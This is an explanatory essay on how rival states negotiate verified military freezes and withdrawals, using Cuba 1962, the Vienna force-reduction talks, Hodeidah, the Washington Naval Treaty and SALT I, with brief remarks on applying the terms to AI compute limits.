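# Verified freezes and withdrawals of military forces: how rivals negotiate them, and whether the terms could apply to AI

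## What a freeze or a withdrawal is, and why rivals struggle to agree one

A freeze is an agreement not to increase a defined military capability beyond what each side has on an agreed date. A withdrawal is an agreement to move defined forces or weapons out of a defined area by an agreed date. Rival states have negotiated both for at least two centuries, and most of these agreements depend on each side being able to check the other. Some researchers now propose similar limits on artificial intelligence (AI), with computer chips counted instead of missiles.

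The Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba in November 1962 is a useful first case because the American and Soviet governments improvised it in a few weeks and faced most of the difficulties that arise in slower negotiations.

### Counting missiles at sea

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated a settlement in letters, extracts of which the State Department has published. Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to stop work on the bases, remove the weapons under United Nations observation, and promise not to bring them back. In return, the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba once the UN arrangements were in place. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal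 on 28 October.

Hours before Khrushchev's announcement, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, had agreed with the Soviet ambassador to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a concession the letters did not mention. This concession remained secret for almost three decades, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). The missiles were gone by the end of April 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*.

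Neither government had consulted Fidel Castro, who refused to admit UN inspectors unless inspectors could also watch the United States dismantle the bases where Cuban exiles trained to attack him. As a substitute, the Soviet side suggested that the Red Cross check cargoes entering Cuba, but the idea nearly collapsed over who would pay to charter the ships. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet negotiator at the UN, made the offer that worked. Moscow would name the ships carrying the missiles home, and American warships could come alongside and count the missiles. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* gives a day-by-day account of the offer.

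Washington accepted on 7 November and received the names of nine ships. The Soviet captains did not keep to the agreed route, so the Navy had to search for them. One ship, the Volgoles, refused to uncover its cargo on 8 November but complied the next morning. Crews generally rolled back the canvas to show long cylinders in a watertight inner wrapping, which the Pentagon told its ships not to ask anyone to open. The Navy was therefore counting missile-shaped objects without seeing the missiles themselves. By 11 November it had seen and photographed 42 of these objects on eight ships. The ninth ship carried troops and equipment.

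Kuznetsov had also declared 42 missiles, so the count confirmed his declaration but did not show that it was complete. Central Intelligence Agency analysts tried to determine whether it was in a memorandum of 29 November, which appears in the agency's *The Aftermath*. They had identified nine launch sites with four launchers each. Soviet practice was to supply two missiles per launcher, which implied a planned force of 72. But the quarantine had turned back five of the seven Soviet ships known to be able to carry missiles, so much of that force had probably never arrived. The analysts then looked at earlier voyages. Thirteen could have brought missiles, six of those almost certainly had, and each ship had probably carried six or seven missiles.

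| Missiles in Cuba | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 80 | Estimate by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 30 October | Navy Department Library |
| 33 | Medium-range missiles identified on the island | CIA |
| At least 36 | Six voyages with six missiles each | CIA |
| 42 | Soviet declaration | Navy Department Library |
| 42 | Count on the decks of departing ships | Navy Department Library |

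The CIA concluded that 42 was consistent with its evidence. It could not rule out more, but concluded that any others would be few.

Nobody counted nuclear warheads. A helicopter flew a neutron detector over one ship, with inconclusive results. Repeat flights over two ships found nothing, and the Navy cancelled the rest. The National Security Archive (2013) established from Soviet and American documents that American intelligence did not detect a single warhead in Cuba during the crisis. Ninety-eight warheads for short-range weapons stayed on the island until 1 December. Leaving them there broke no promise, because the letters had not mentioned them. Castro's refusal to admit inspectors may also have made less difference to counting warheads than it seemed to at the time. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy to Havana, told Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically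 impossible to locate warheads.

### The terms, applied to Cuba

Kennedy demanded a freeze when he called for work on the bases to stop, and the Soviet Union made a withdrawal when it shipped its 42 missiles home. A reduction lowers the total a state possesses, usually by destroying weapons or disbanding units. The withdrawal was not a reduction, because the Soviet arsenal was no smaller afterward.

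The historian Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, separates agreements that limit how much a state has from agreements that restrict what it may keep in a particular area. Agreements of the second kind include those that create demilitarized zones, where the parties agree to exclude certain forces and weapons, whoever claims the area. Few such zones are free of all weapons. When the United States and Britain agreed to limit their navies on the Great Lakes in 1817, each kept one small vessel with a single cannon on Lake Ontario. After the 1962 missile crisis, Cuba was closed to one class of Soviet weapon but remained heavily armed. According to CIA figures, anti-aircraft missiles, fighters and the equipment of four armoured combat groups were still there at the end of that November.

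A baseline is an agreed count of what each side holds, and where, when an agreement starts. In Cuba the only baseline was the Soviet declaration, and the two sides had not agreed which weapons it should cover. Khrushchev had promised to remove "those means which you regard as offensive means". Washington took this to include IL-28 bombers, which Moscow had told Castro he could keep. The chief of the US Navy wanted to include submarines as well. Kennedy kept the quarantine in force until 20 November, when he announced that the Soviets would remove the bombers. The count on the departing ships came to 42 aircraft fuselages. The Navy Department Library describes a Soviet crew taking the ends off nine crates to show what was inside.

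Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification also includes judging from that information whether the party is complying with the agreement. SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, puts monitoring first, then the processing and analysis of the data, and then the decision whether an event is a violation. The photographs of the decks were monitoring, which became verification once the CIA added its argument about hatches, voyages and loads.

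National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other technical collection, which need no permission from the state observed. Many treaties forbid the parties to interfere with these means or hide things from them, provided that the collection respects international law. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place covered by the agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Cuban check as national technical means, but the check does not fit the term exactly. American aircraft crossed Cuban airspace against Cuba's wishes, and the count at sea needed Soviet sailors to pull back the canvas. The check therefore required more cooperation than satellite photography does, but gave less access than an inspector on the island would have had.

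### Why each side doubts the other

Khrushchev wrote on 27 October that the missiles were "not there for the purpose of attack". He later told Castro that he had sent them to protect the Cuban revolution. Washington could not confirm that purpose, since a missile that deters an invasion can also destroy a city. Students of international relations call this problem the security dilemma. One side's defensive measures look like a threat to the other, which arms in response. Khrushchev also saw a threat in American manoeuvres codenamed Ortsac, "Castro" spelled backwards, which he took as preparation for an invasion. A Pentagon study written about two weeks after the settlement described the missiles as a deliberate test of American nerve.

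The dilemma does not explain everything about 1962. Khrushchev also told the Czechoslovak leader, with some satisfaction, that he had shown the Americans that Soviet missiles were as strong as theirs, and he had shipped the missiles to Cuba in secret, which made it harder to see his motives as innocent. Still, the dilemma explains why even a government with no aggressive plans may find it hard to obtain a freeze. Checking compliance can make matters worse, because photographs that show a missile site being dismantled would also help a bomber crew find it. Researchers have since developed a formal model of how much observation a state can safely accept.

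The second obstacle, known as the commitment problem, is that a side that gives something up may be unable to hold the other to its promise later. If it foresees this, it may refuse to give anything up. Khrushchev described the problem almost exactly in a letter to Kennedy on 11 December. The Soviet Union had visibly removed its missiles and bombers, but the American promise not to invade had no completion date, so the United States could never show in the same way that it had kept its word. Khrushchev asked Kennedy to register the commitment at the United Nations and hoped it would outlast Kennedy's presidency.

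Three days later, Kennedy replied that he too needed assurance that the weapons would not return and that Cuba would commit no aggression against its neighbours. He had a point, since his original offer depended on UN arrangements that Castro had blocked. But the Soviet side had reason to suspect delay, and Kuznetsov had already accused the Americans of stalling to avoid a formal pledge, according to the State Department's *CIA memorandum prepared for the Executive Committee of the NSC, November 19*. Moscow had wanted the bombers to leave only as part of a final settlement, and it had less to bargain with once it let them go first.

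A later American memorandum calls the understanding implicit and "never formally buttoned down", but notes that the missiles had not returned to Cuba and the United States had not invaded. An unsigned promise can therefore last when both governments have their own reasons to keep it. Negotiators who expect those reasons to change will want something firmer, and they often exchange concessions in stages so that neither side has to give up everything first.

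### More than two parties

Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated as if they were the only parties, but Castro showed in November that the settlement also depended on him. Inspectors would have to work on territory he controlled, and the American negotiator John McCloy believed that the bombers legally belonged to Cuba. Castro also ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, which could have wrecked the settlement even if Moscow carried it out faithfully.

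A third party can acquire what the rivals are giving up. Moscow had promised to turn the short-range nuclear weapons over to Cuban forces, and Castro told his representative at the UN that Cuba possessed them and should keep them. If the transfer had gone ahead, Cuba would have become a nuclear power without anyone breaching the Kennedy–Khrushchev letters. Mikoyan came to think that the Soviet Union could not control its ally. He got permission to take the warheads home and falsely told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer.

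Limits are also harder to agree when they apply to alliances. A ceiling is the largest number of a counted item that a party or group of parties may hold. If one ceiling covers a whole alliance, its members have to divide it among themselves, and a tank that one ally gives up may end up in another ally's army. NATO and the Warsaw Pact accepted ceilings of this sort in 1990, when they limited conventional forces in Europe.

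Third parties can also help. A neutral body can inspect sites where a rival's officers would be unwelcome, and a powerful state can guarantee an agreement by promising to act against whoever breaks it. Khrushchev proposed that people trusted by the UN Security Council check both Cuba and Turkey, and noted that both governments would have to consent. Without Cuba's consent, the UN could do very little.

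### How much checking is enough

No inspection system finds everything, and the American and Soviet governments disagreed during the Cold War about how much that mattered. The American arms control agency called verification "the critical element" of arms control, while the Soviet government said in a statement that it wanted only as much as was truly necessary. The most widely used standard for how much is enough comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who gave it at Senate hearings in 1988 on a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. He said verification is effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Verification can meet this standard even if it misses small violations.

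The CIA had reasoned in much the same way in 1962. It argued in a memorandum that any missiles still hidden in Cuba would be too few to matter strategically, and that the Soviet Union could not prepare them for a surprise attack without a serious risk of discovery. The military provided the other half of the standard, the ability to respond. While the bombers were leaving, the Joint Chiefs proposed keeping forces ready to attack the bombers within 48 hours, restore the quarantine within 72 hours and invade Cuba within 18 days.

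Nitze's test applies only to violations, so it does not cover the short-range warheads, which lay outside the agreement. They were militarily significant, since an American invasion force would probably have met them on the beaches, and nobody detected them. The Americans needed a list that included these warheads, because better inspection of the items already promised would not have solved the problem.

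The standard also leaves governments to define "significant" and "in time", and different parts of a government may want different amounts of proof. SIPRI asks, for example, whether the Soviet Union demonstrates compliance for the American president or for the Senate. How much observation is needed depends largely on breakout time, meaning how long a party that stops complying needs to gain a militarily important advantage. If that takes years, an annual visit may be enough, but if it takes days, observation has to be almost continuous.

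### The decisions in order

Negotiators therefore begin by listing what the agreement counts and how much of it each side has. They then set the level at which to stop, which is hardest to settle when one side is ahead. If the agreement concerns a place, they have to draw a line or a zone, perhaps across land that both sides claim. They must also decide who moves first and what the other side owes at each step. Then they design the inspections, and each government has to judge how much inspection it can accept without exposing itself to attack. Last, they settle what happens after a suspected breach, who hears the dispute, and how a party may leave. An agreement to limit AI would require the same decisions about chips, models and training runs, but rival states would first have to be willing to accept limits.

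## Agreeing what is counted and how much each side has

Negotiators have to choose a unit of account, the thing the parties will limit and inspectors will count. They can count people, weapons, launchers or whole military units. They also have to decide whether stored equipment counts along with equipment in service, and how inspectors will recognise an item. Every choice makes some things easy to check and leaves others unrestricted.

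| Choice | What outsiders can check most easily | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| People | The departure of a known group of soldiers | Weapons the soldiers leave behind |
| Weapons | Large items such as tanks | Troop numbers and smaller weapons |
| Launchers | Silos, submarines and large vehicles | Spare missiles and warheads |
| Military units | A division leaving its barracks | The size and equipment of the units that stay |
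| Deployed items only | Bases in daily use | Stocks in depots |
| Deployed and stored items | Little, without entry to the depots | Undeclared depots |
| Definition by appearance | Anything a camera can see | Differences on the inside |
| Definition by tested performance | Test flights that foreign sensors can follow | Abilities that nobody has tested |
| Definition by named list | Known types | New types that are not on the list |

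### What a count leaves out

Whole units are hard to hide, but the amount of equipment in them can change. In 1974 American intelligence agencies raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in Central Europe by about 500. The CIA (1974) explained that the Soviet Union had been adding tanks to each division for four or five years, but earlier estimates had assumed that only some divisions had received them. A limit on the number of divisions would have permitted the whole increase.

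The choice of unit can determine which side appears to be ahead. British figures for 1987 gave the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact three tanks for every NATO tank, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament. A Pact document from the same year, which the political scientist Christoph Bluth cites from German military archives, counted divisions and independent brigades. It listed 71 divisions and 76 brigades for NATO, and 73 divisions and 16 brigades for the Pact. Adjusted for the smaller size of Pact divisions, the count put NATO ahead by 50%.

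A limit on troop numbers does not limit weapons. When NATO offered in 1973 to withdraw 29,000 American soldiers from Central Europe, it planned to leave their equipment there in case they returned. The Warsaw Pact wanted departing foreign troops to take everything with them. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) recounts the Pact's argument that removing soldiers without their arms would not really reduce the destructive power available in a war. Some Western critics also disliked counting people. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued in *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* that tanks and aircraft were the more destabilising part of the imbalance.

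The American and Soviet negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) named the missile types, eight systems in all. For each one they listed the missiles, launchers and support equipment at every base, with map coordinates, including items under repair or in storage. The list came to 73 pages, with a longer volume of site diagrams and photographs, according to Graham and Ifft (1991), both American arms control officials, in *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties*. They contrast it with SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, whose data consisted of numbers in ten categories, which was considered a breakthrough in openness at the time.

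### Making the baseline

Once the parties have chosen their categories, each reports what it holds. It is best if they exchange reports at the same time, because a party that reports second can adjust its figures to match what the other side already believes. Both reports should describe holdings on the same past cut-off date, so that ordinary troop movements do not look like errors. Inspectors then visit declared sites to check the figures. Under the INF treaty, these visits began 30 days after the treaty took effect and had to finish by day 90.

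The parties also need a way to correct the figures later, since any baseline starts to go out of date the day after the cut-off. The INF negotiators had made their data part of the treaty, so a change could have required a new round of ratification. Graham and Ifft explain that the negotiators avoided this by agreeing that technical changes to "improve the viability and effectiveness" of the treaty would not be amendments.

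### Vienna: who counts as a soldier

NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna for more than fifteen years without agreeing a baseline. Their talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened on 30 October 1973 and concerned troops in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on NATO's side, and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Pact's. These seven states would accept limits on their forces in the area, as would four others with troops there, the United States, Canada and Britain for NATO and the Soviet Union for the Pact. Eight more states attended without accepting limits. France stayed away because it objected to negotiations between blocs.

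The two sides even disagreed about which countries the limits should cover. NATO wanted to include Hungary, where the Soviet Union had 40,000 troops, and the Warsaw Pact replied that Italy should then be included too. The dispute delayed the preparatory talks for more than three months, and in the end both countries were left out.

Both sides joined the talks mainly for reasons other than troop cuts. The Nixon administration wanted an argument against Senator Mike Mansfield, who was campaigning to bring American soldiers home without waiting for Soviet cuts. The Soviet Union joined in exchange for Western attendance at a conference on European security, and it hoped to limit the West German army. NATO proposed a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance, while the Pact at first wanted equal percentage cuts. NATO needed a count of the Pact's troops to work out how far they exceeded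 the ceiling. The Pact maintained that the two sides were already equal, so it saw no need to agree the figures.

NATO began in November 1973 with an estimate of 925,000 Pact ground troops, against 777,000 of its own. The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops as of 1 January that year. NATO's revised estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher. The two sides' figures for air force personnel differed by only 17,700.

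According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), the Pact would have had to remove 105,000 ground troops to reach the ceiling if its own figures were right, and more than 260,000 if NATO's were. The number of soldiers in dispute was therefore larger than the entire cut the Pact accepted it would have to make.

Further exchanges did not narrow the gap. In March 1978 the two sides broke down their totals and found that they differed most over Soviet and Polish forces. New figures for January 1980 again left a difference of about 150,000. By January 1986 it was about 180,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*.

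Brady thought the gap between NATO's total and the Pact's might be due to different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted people who did jobs that normally belong to ground forces. A soldier in army uniform who did some other job would therefore be in NATO's total but not the Pact's. If so, the gap could have arisen without either side lying.

NATO asked for figures on each division to find where the difference lay. The Pact accused NATO of using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised, and NATO could not promise that the extra detail would settle anything. The accusation may have been convenient, but it had some basis, because a list of how many soldiers each division had would also have shown NATO's planners which divisions were weak. NATO's own figures for the Pact were estimates that its analysts sometimes had to revise, as they did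 with the 500 tanks.

### Attempts to go round the dispute

The negotiators tried to reduce how much they had to agree on. In June 1978 the Pact accepted the 700,000 ceiling, provided that NATO accepted the Pact's figures. In December 1979 NATO proposed to begin by withdrawing 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet soldiers. This first step required agreed figures only for American and Soviet ground forces, leaving the other figures for later. The Pact offered to withdraw 20,000 Soviet soldiers. It argued that this was really 40,000, because the Soviet Union said it had already withdrawn 20,000 from East Germany on its own initiative.

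In November 1980 the Pact proposed that both alliances freeze their forces for three years at the figures already declared. NATO also wanted a freeze between the stages of reduction, but only after the two sides had agreed on the data. If NATO's higher estimate of Pact forces was right, a freeze at the declared figure would have put the Pact in breach on the first day. A promise not to increase existing forces, whatever their size, would have avoided this, but nobody could have checked it without knowing the starting number.

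West Germany later suggested that the Americans and Soviets make a first, verified withdrawal before the alliances agreed on their data, according to a secret memorandum that the CIA has released. In the meantime, all the states concerned would promise not to increase their forces.

NATO made an offer along these lines on 5 December 1985. President Ronald Reagan said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1985) that NATO would stop insisting that the two sides agree on Warsaw Pact troop levels before signing. The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500, and neither alliance would increase its forces in the area for the next three years.

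In return, NATO wanted inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Proposes Military Pullback for Central Europe*. The departing troops would pass through special control points. Each side would then hand over data on its remaining forces down to the battalion, including the location of each battalion's barracks, and could carry out 30 inspections a year to check the numbers. The arrangement would lapse after three years unless the parties agreed to further cuts.

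This would have only postponed the data dispute, because inspectors would have arrived at Pact barracks with a list of soldiers but no agreed rule for who belonged on it. Inspections would have exposed false figures, but inspectors who counted everyone in uniform might also have reported a violation when the figures were honest by the Pact's own rule. The Pact therefore had reason to refuse in either case, unless the two sides first agreed whom to count.

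The Pact objected to the verification more than to the size of the cuts. Its own proposal in 1985 was for cuts of 6,500 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers. In April 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised dependable verification of conventional cuts, including on-site inspections, but his negotiators in Vienna did not act on the promise. In a statement that May, held by the Reagan Library (1986), the United States complained that the Pact was recycling verification ideas two or three years old. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that in January 1987 the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Mikhailov, called NATO's offer meaningless and asked for a "simple agreement" without verification measures.

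The talks ended in 1989 with no treaty. The British government blamed the Pact for withholding information and for failing to respond to the 1985 offer. Nelson puts more weight on senior leaders' lack of interest and on proposals that would have done little to prevent the surprise attack both sides feared. Events after 1985 give her some support, since NATO gave up its demand for agreed data and still got no treaty. But the inspections NATO asked for would have produced much of the same information, so NATO never offered the Pact a cut without disclosure. By then Gorbachev also wanted broader talks, which gave both sides less reason to save these.

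### Hodeidah: whose forces are local

Unlike the Vienna dispute over troop numbers, the dispute in Hodeidah, on Yemen's Red Sea coast, was about which side the soldiers belonged to. On 13 December 2018, Yemen's internationally recognised government and the Houthis, the armed movement that held the city, agreed in Stockholm to redeploy their forces away from the city and from the ports of Hodeidah, Salif and Ras Issa. Local security forces would take over.

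The negotiators did not specify which forces counted as "local". The government could take the word to mean police and coast guards who answered to its own ministries. The Houthis could take it to mean whoever was then doing those jobs in Hodeidah under Houthi control. Each side could sign without conceding control of the ports, which were much of what they were fighting over.

In May 2019 the Houthis handed the ports to a coast guard. The government said the coast guard was itself Houthi, so control of the ports had not changed. The United Nations had set up a mission, UNMHA, that January to support the agreement. Its observers could see men in coast guard uniform at the ports, but they could not determine whose orders the men followed. To do so, the mission would have needed a list of eligible people that both sides had accepted, or a rule for vetting them.

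The mission stayed for seven years. In July 2025 the Security Council renewed its mandate for only six months, and on 27 January 2026 it approved a final two months by thirteen votes, with China and Russia abstaining. The American representative said that Houthi obstruction had left the mission without a purpose. Denmark's representative valued its work but thought it could no longer carry out its full mandate while the Houthis were detaining UN staff. Russia and China replied that the mission had helped to keep the area stable, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of UN Mission to Support Hudaydah Agreement* (2026). The mandate ended on 31 March 2026, and the UN special envoy's office continues the UN's peace efforts in Yemen, as UNMHA (2026) announced.

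The agreement did not define "local", so the Houthis could claim to have carried out their part, and the mission had no agreed test for rejecting the claim. Better wording would have made it easier to show who was at fault. It alone would probably not have saved the mission, since a party that detains UN staff can obstruct a precise agreement too.

### Signs that a definition will fail

Negotiators should be wary of ending a dispute with wording vague enough for both sides to sign. The SALT II negotiators did this deliberately. The United States wanted to ban the Soviet Union from encrypting the performance measurements that missiles radio to the ground during test flights, but the Soviet side refused. They settled on a text that allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, and did not say when that would be. Graham and Ifft call this a calculated risk. The Soviet Union went on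 to encrypt more, the United States charged it with a violation, and Moscow answered that its encryption did not impede verification.

Translation can cause the same problem by accident. The test ban treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions that spread radioactive "debris" beyond the borders of the state responsible. The English word includes gases, but the Russian word covers only particles. According to Graham and Ifft, the difference led to years of accusations and denials.

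A definition is also weak if it depends on something inspectors cannot observe, such as a soldier's real job or a coast guard's loyalty. Rivals are likely to contest it if another reasonable definition would change the result. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published figures of 3.6 million troops for itself and 3.7 million for NATO in and around Europe. NATO's totals had been 3.1 million for the Pact and 2.2 million for itself. The totals differed mainly because the Pact included naval and air force personnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

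Before signing, negotiators could check for these weaknesses by giving both delegations the same list of awkward cases, such as a uniformed construction worker or a newly appointed coast guard, and asking each to decide separately who counts. If the answers differ, the definition needs more work.

### Whether the baseline must come first

The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba before anyone had agreed how many there were. All of them had to go, so any missile that remained would have been a violation whatever the original number. A small withdrawal of fixed size can also begin without a baseline, because observers need only count the soldiers who leave. The difficulty comes afterwards, when each side wants to know that the other has not replaced them. NATO's 1985 offer relied on inspections to check this.

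A treaty can also take effect before its verification procedures are complete. After the INF treaty came into force, the two governments spent another two years negotiating 150 pages of rules for verifying it. They were already carrying out the treaty successfully, and Graham and Ifft conclude that sufficient goodwill can make up for missing procedures. But the governments had agreed on the list of missiles beforehand, so their experience does not show that goodwill can replace such a list.

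The talks that followed Vienna are a better test. They opened in March 1989, covered conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals, and focused much more on weapons. The Pact had just declared 59,500 tanks, 8,000 more than NATO had estimated. American officials rejected the Pact's claim that the two alliances were roughly equal, but one called the figures "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

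Months later the two sides still had not agreed how much equipment each had in Europe or which aircraft to count. But the Heritage Foundation acknowledged in *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* that they had made remarkably quick progress. They signed a treaty in November 1990. It must have helped that tanks are easier to count than soldiers, but Soviet policy had also changed, and the case does not show which mattered more.

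Rivals can therefore negotiate limits, and even begin a withdrawal, while they still dispute the totals. Delaying agreement on the totals is safer than delaying agreement on what counts, because inspectors can correct a wrong number only if both sides would count the same things. A freeze leaves less room for delay because it limits each side to what it has at the start. In Vienna, a dispute over 150,000 soldiers was also a dispute over how many the freeze would allow.

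## Setting the level when one side is ahead

Rivals who agree on what to count still have to decide how much each may keep. If one side has more, a limit that looks neutral can preserve its advantage or remove it.

### Four rules, one example

Suppose state A has 150 units of some weapon and state B has 100. Instead of a freeze, they could agree on a proportional cut, in which both give up the same percentage. They could also agree on one ceiling for both, or on a fixed ratio of B's units to A's.

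| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | Ratio | Gap | A gives up | B gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 150 | 100 | 1.5 to 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% cut | 120 | 80 | 1.5 to 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Equal ceiling of 90 | 90 | 90 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3, with A held to 125 | 125 | 75 | 1.67 to 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Under a freeze, neither side gives up any weapons and A keeps its lead. The 20% cut narrows the gap but keeps the ratio the same. The equal ceiling strongly favours B. A fixed ratio writes A's lead into the treaty and can still look fair. In the last row, both sides give up 25 units, but A's lead grows as a ratio.

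If the units are nuclear missiles, B may care less about the ratio or the gap than about how many of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. Suppose A must use two missiles to destroy one of B's. Under the freeze, A could destroy 75, and B would have 25 left to retaliate with. After the 20% cut only 20 would survive, so B would be less safe even though the gap had narrowed. Under the equal ceiling 45 would survive, and under the fixed ratio 13 would.

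The height of a ceiling also matters. An equal ceiling of 120 would require A to give up 30 units and let B build 20 more. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes a possible limit of this kind, under which the United States, Russia and China could each deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers. China might accept because it would probably stay below 700 even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. However, the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification, according to the article.

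States tend to favour the rule that suits their position. In the Vienna talks, NATO believed the Warsaw Pact had more troops and sought an equal ceiling for both alliances.

### Closing a gap with something else

B may accept 100 units against A's 150 if A gives way on something else. In *No Losers*, for example, George Perkovich, an American specialist on nuclear policy, suggests that the United States could offer China talks on trading limits on missile interceptors for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. A state with few missiles has good reason to worry about interceptors, because each missile they stop is a larger share of its force.

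The parties have no neutral way to set an exchange rate for these trades. How many interceptors equal one missile depends on how well the interceptors work, which the two sides will judge differently. A government may also have to make concessions at home. Perkovich writes that American presidents usually need the support of military leaders for an agreement, and that they get it by funding weapons the agreement does not limit. A limit on one weapon can therefore lead to more spending on another.

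### Washington, 1922: a lead written into a treaty

In 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year pause in building capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. He also proposed a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets. France and Italy joined, and the five powers signed in February 1922. The treaty set these totals for the capital ships each could eventually keep:

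| Power | Ratio | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 |

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. This mattered because Japanese naval planners believed an attacking fleet had to be about 50% larger than the defender's to win. A 70% ratio would have kept the American fleet just below that margin, but the 60% ratio put it above.

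The United States compensated Japan for accepting a lower tonnage ratio by promising not to fortify certain Pacific islands. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, names the Philippines, Guam, Wake Island and the Aleutians. Britain and Japan accepted similar restrictions on some of their own islands. An American fleet would therefore have had to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan without a strong base nearby, which would have reduced the advantage of having more ships.

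Japan also had to consider that, without a treaty, its share would probably end up below 60%. The United States had begun a large building programme in 1916, which it could afford to finish and Japan could not afford to match. The Americans also had an advantage in the bargaining, because their codebreakers were reading Japanese telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60%.

The treaty restricted the size and guns of individual cruisers but not how many a navy could have, so competition moved to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Spring, who wrote for the Heritage Foundation to oppose a ban on nuclear tests, concludes that the other powers did not honour the terms and that nobody could enforce them. By 1930, he writes, the United States had lost overall naval parity with Britain and its superiority over Japan. But his evidence concerns ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit,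 so it is better evidence of a gap in the treaty than of cheating. The treaty allowed the other navies to build these ships, and the United States could have built more too.

The powers extended the pause in battleship building and limited the smaller ships at a conference in London in 1930. Many Japanese naval officers found their inferior ratio humiliating, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Perkovich argues that a state may cheat or leave if an agreement comes to favour the other side disproportionately. Japan's exit only partly fits his argument, because the ratio had not changed, while Japan had become more ambitious and more willing to pay for a larger fleet.

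### SALT I, 1972: a freeze at unequal numbers

Fifty years after the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States accepted a lower limit on long-range missile launchers than the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson had begun the process in January 1967 with a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He warned that if both sides built missile defences and then more missiles to defeat them, they would incur "colossal costs" without making their peoples much safer. The talks that followed, known as SALT, produced a treaty limiting missile defences and the Interim Agreement, which froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years, both in May 1972.

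The freeze covered launchers already built or under construction. Its text gave no totals for land-based missiles, so the American government relied on its own count of Soviet missiles.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Either side could add submarine launchers, up to a limit of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it retired older launchers in exchange, so the overall totals would stay the same, with the Soviet Union ahead by about 1.4 to 1.

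The Nixon administration accepted the Soviet lead in launchers because the gap would have grown without the freeze. The Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly, and the United States had no plans to add any during the five years. The agreement also did not count long-range bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, or American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. The Soviet Union kept its numerical lead and could go on replacing old missiles with better ones. It also gained a limit on American missile defences, an area in which it feared American technology.

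The most important American advantage was in missiles that could each carry several warheads and aim them at separate targets. The United States had begun deploying these missiles in 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested one. A Minuteman III could carry three warheads but needed only one launcher, so replacing 100 single-warhead missiles with 100 Minuteman IIIs could add 200 warheads without adding any launchers.

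Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, calls the failure to limit multiple warheads one of the most glaring lapses in the history of arms control. He writes that the limits on launchers did little to restrain a massive growth in the number of warheads each side could deliver. The omission helped the United States in 1972. But the Soviet Union soon deployed multiple warheads too, on missiles that were generally larger than the American ones and could carry more, so within a few years the omission had become an American worry.

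Critics in Washington focused on the visible numbers. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads. Jackson had a fair point that the compensation might not last, because the Soviet Union could catch up in warheads while keeping its lead in launchers. But almost any trade between categories would have drawn the same complaint, because the public sees two unequal numbers and has to take the rest of the bargain on trust. Japanese naval officers had reacted to their ratio in much the same way.

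The administration also had to satisfy its own armed forces. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures" (quoted in Perkovich).

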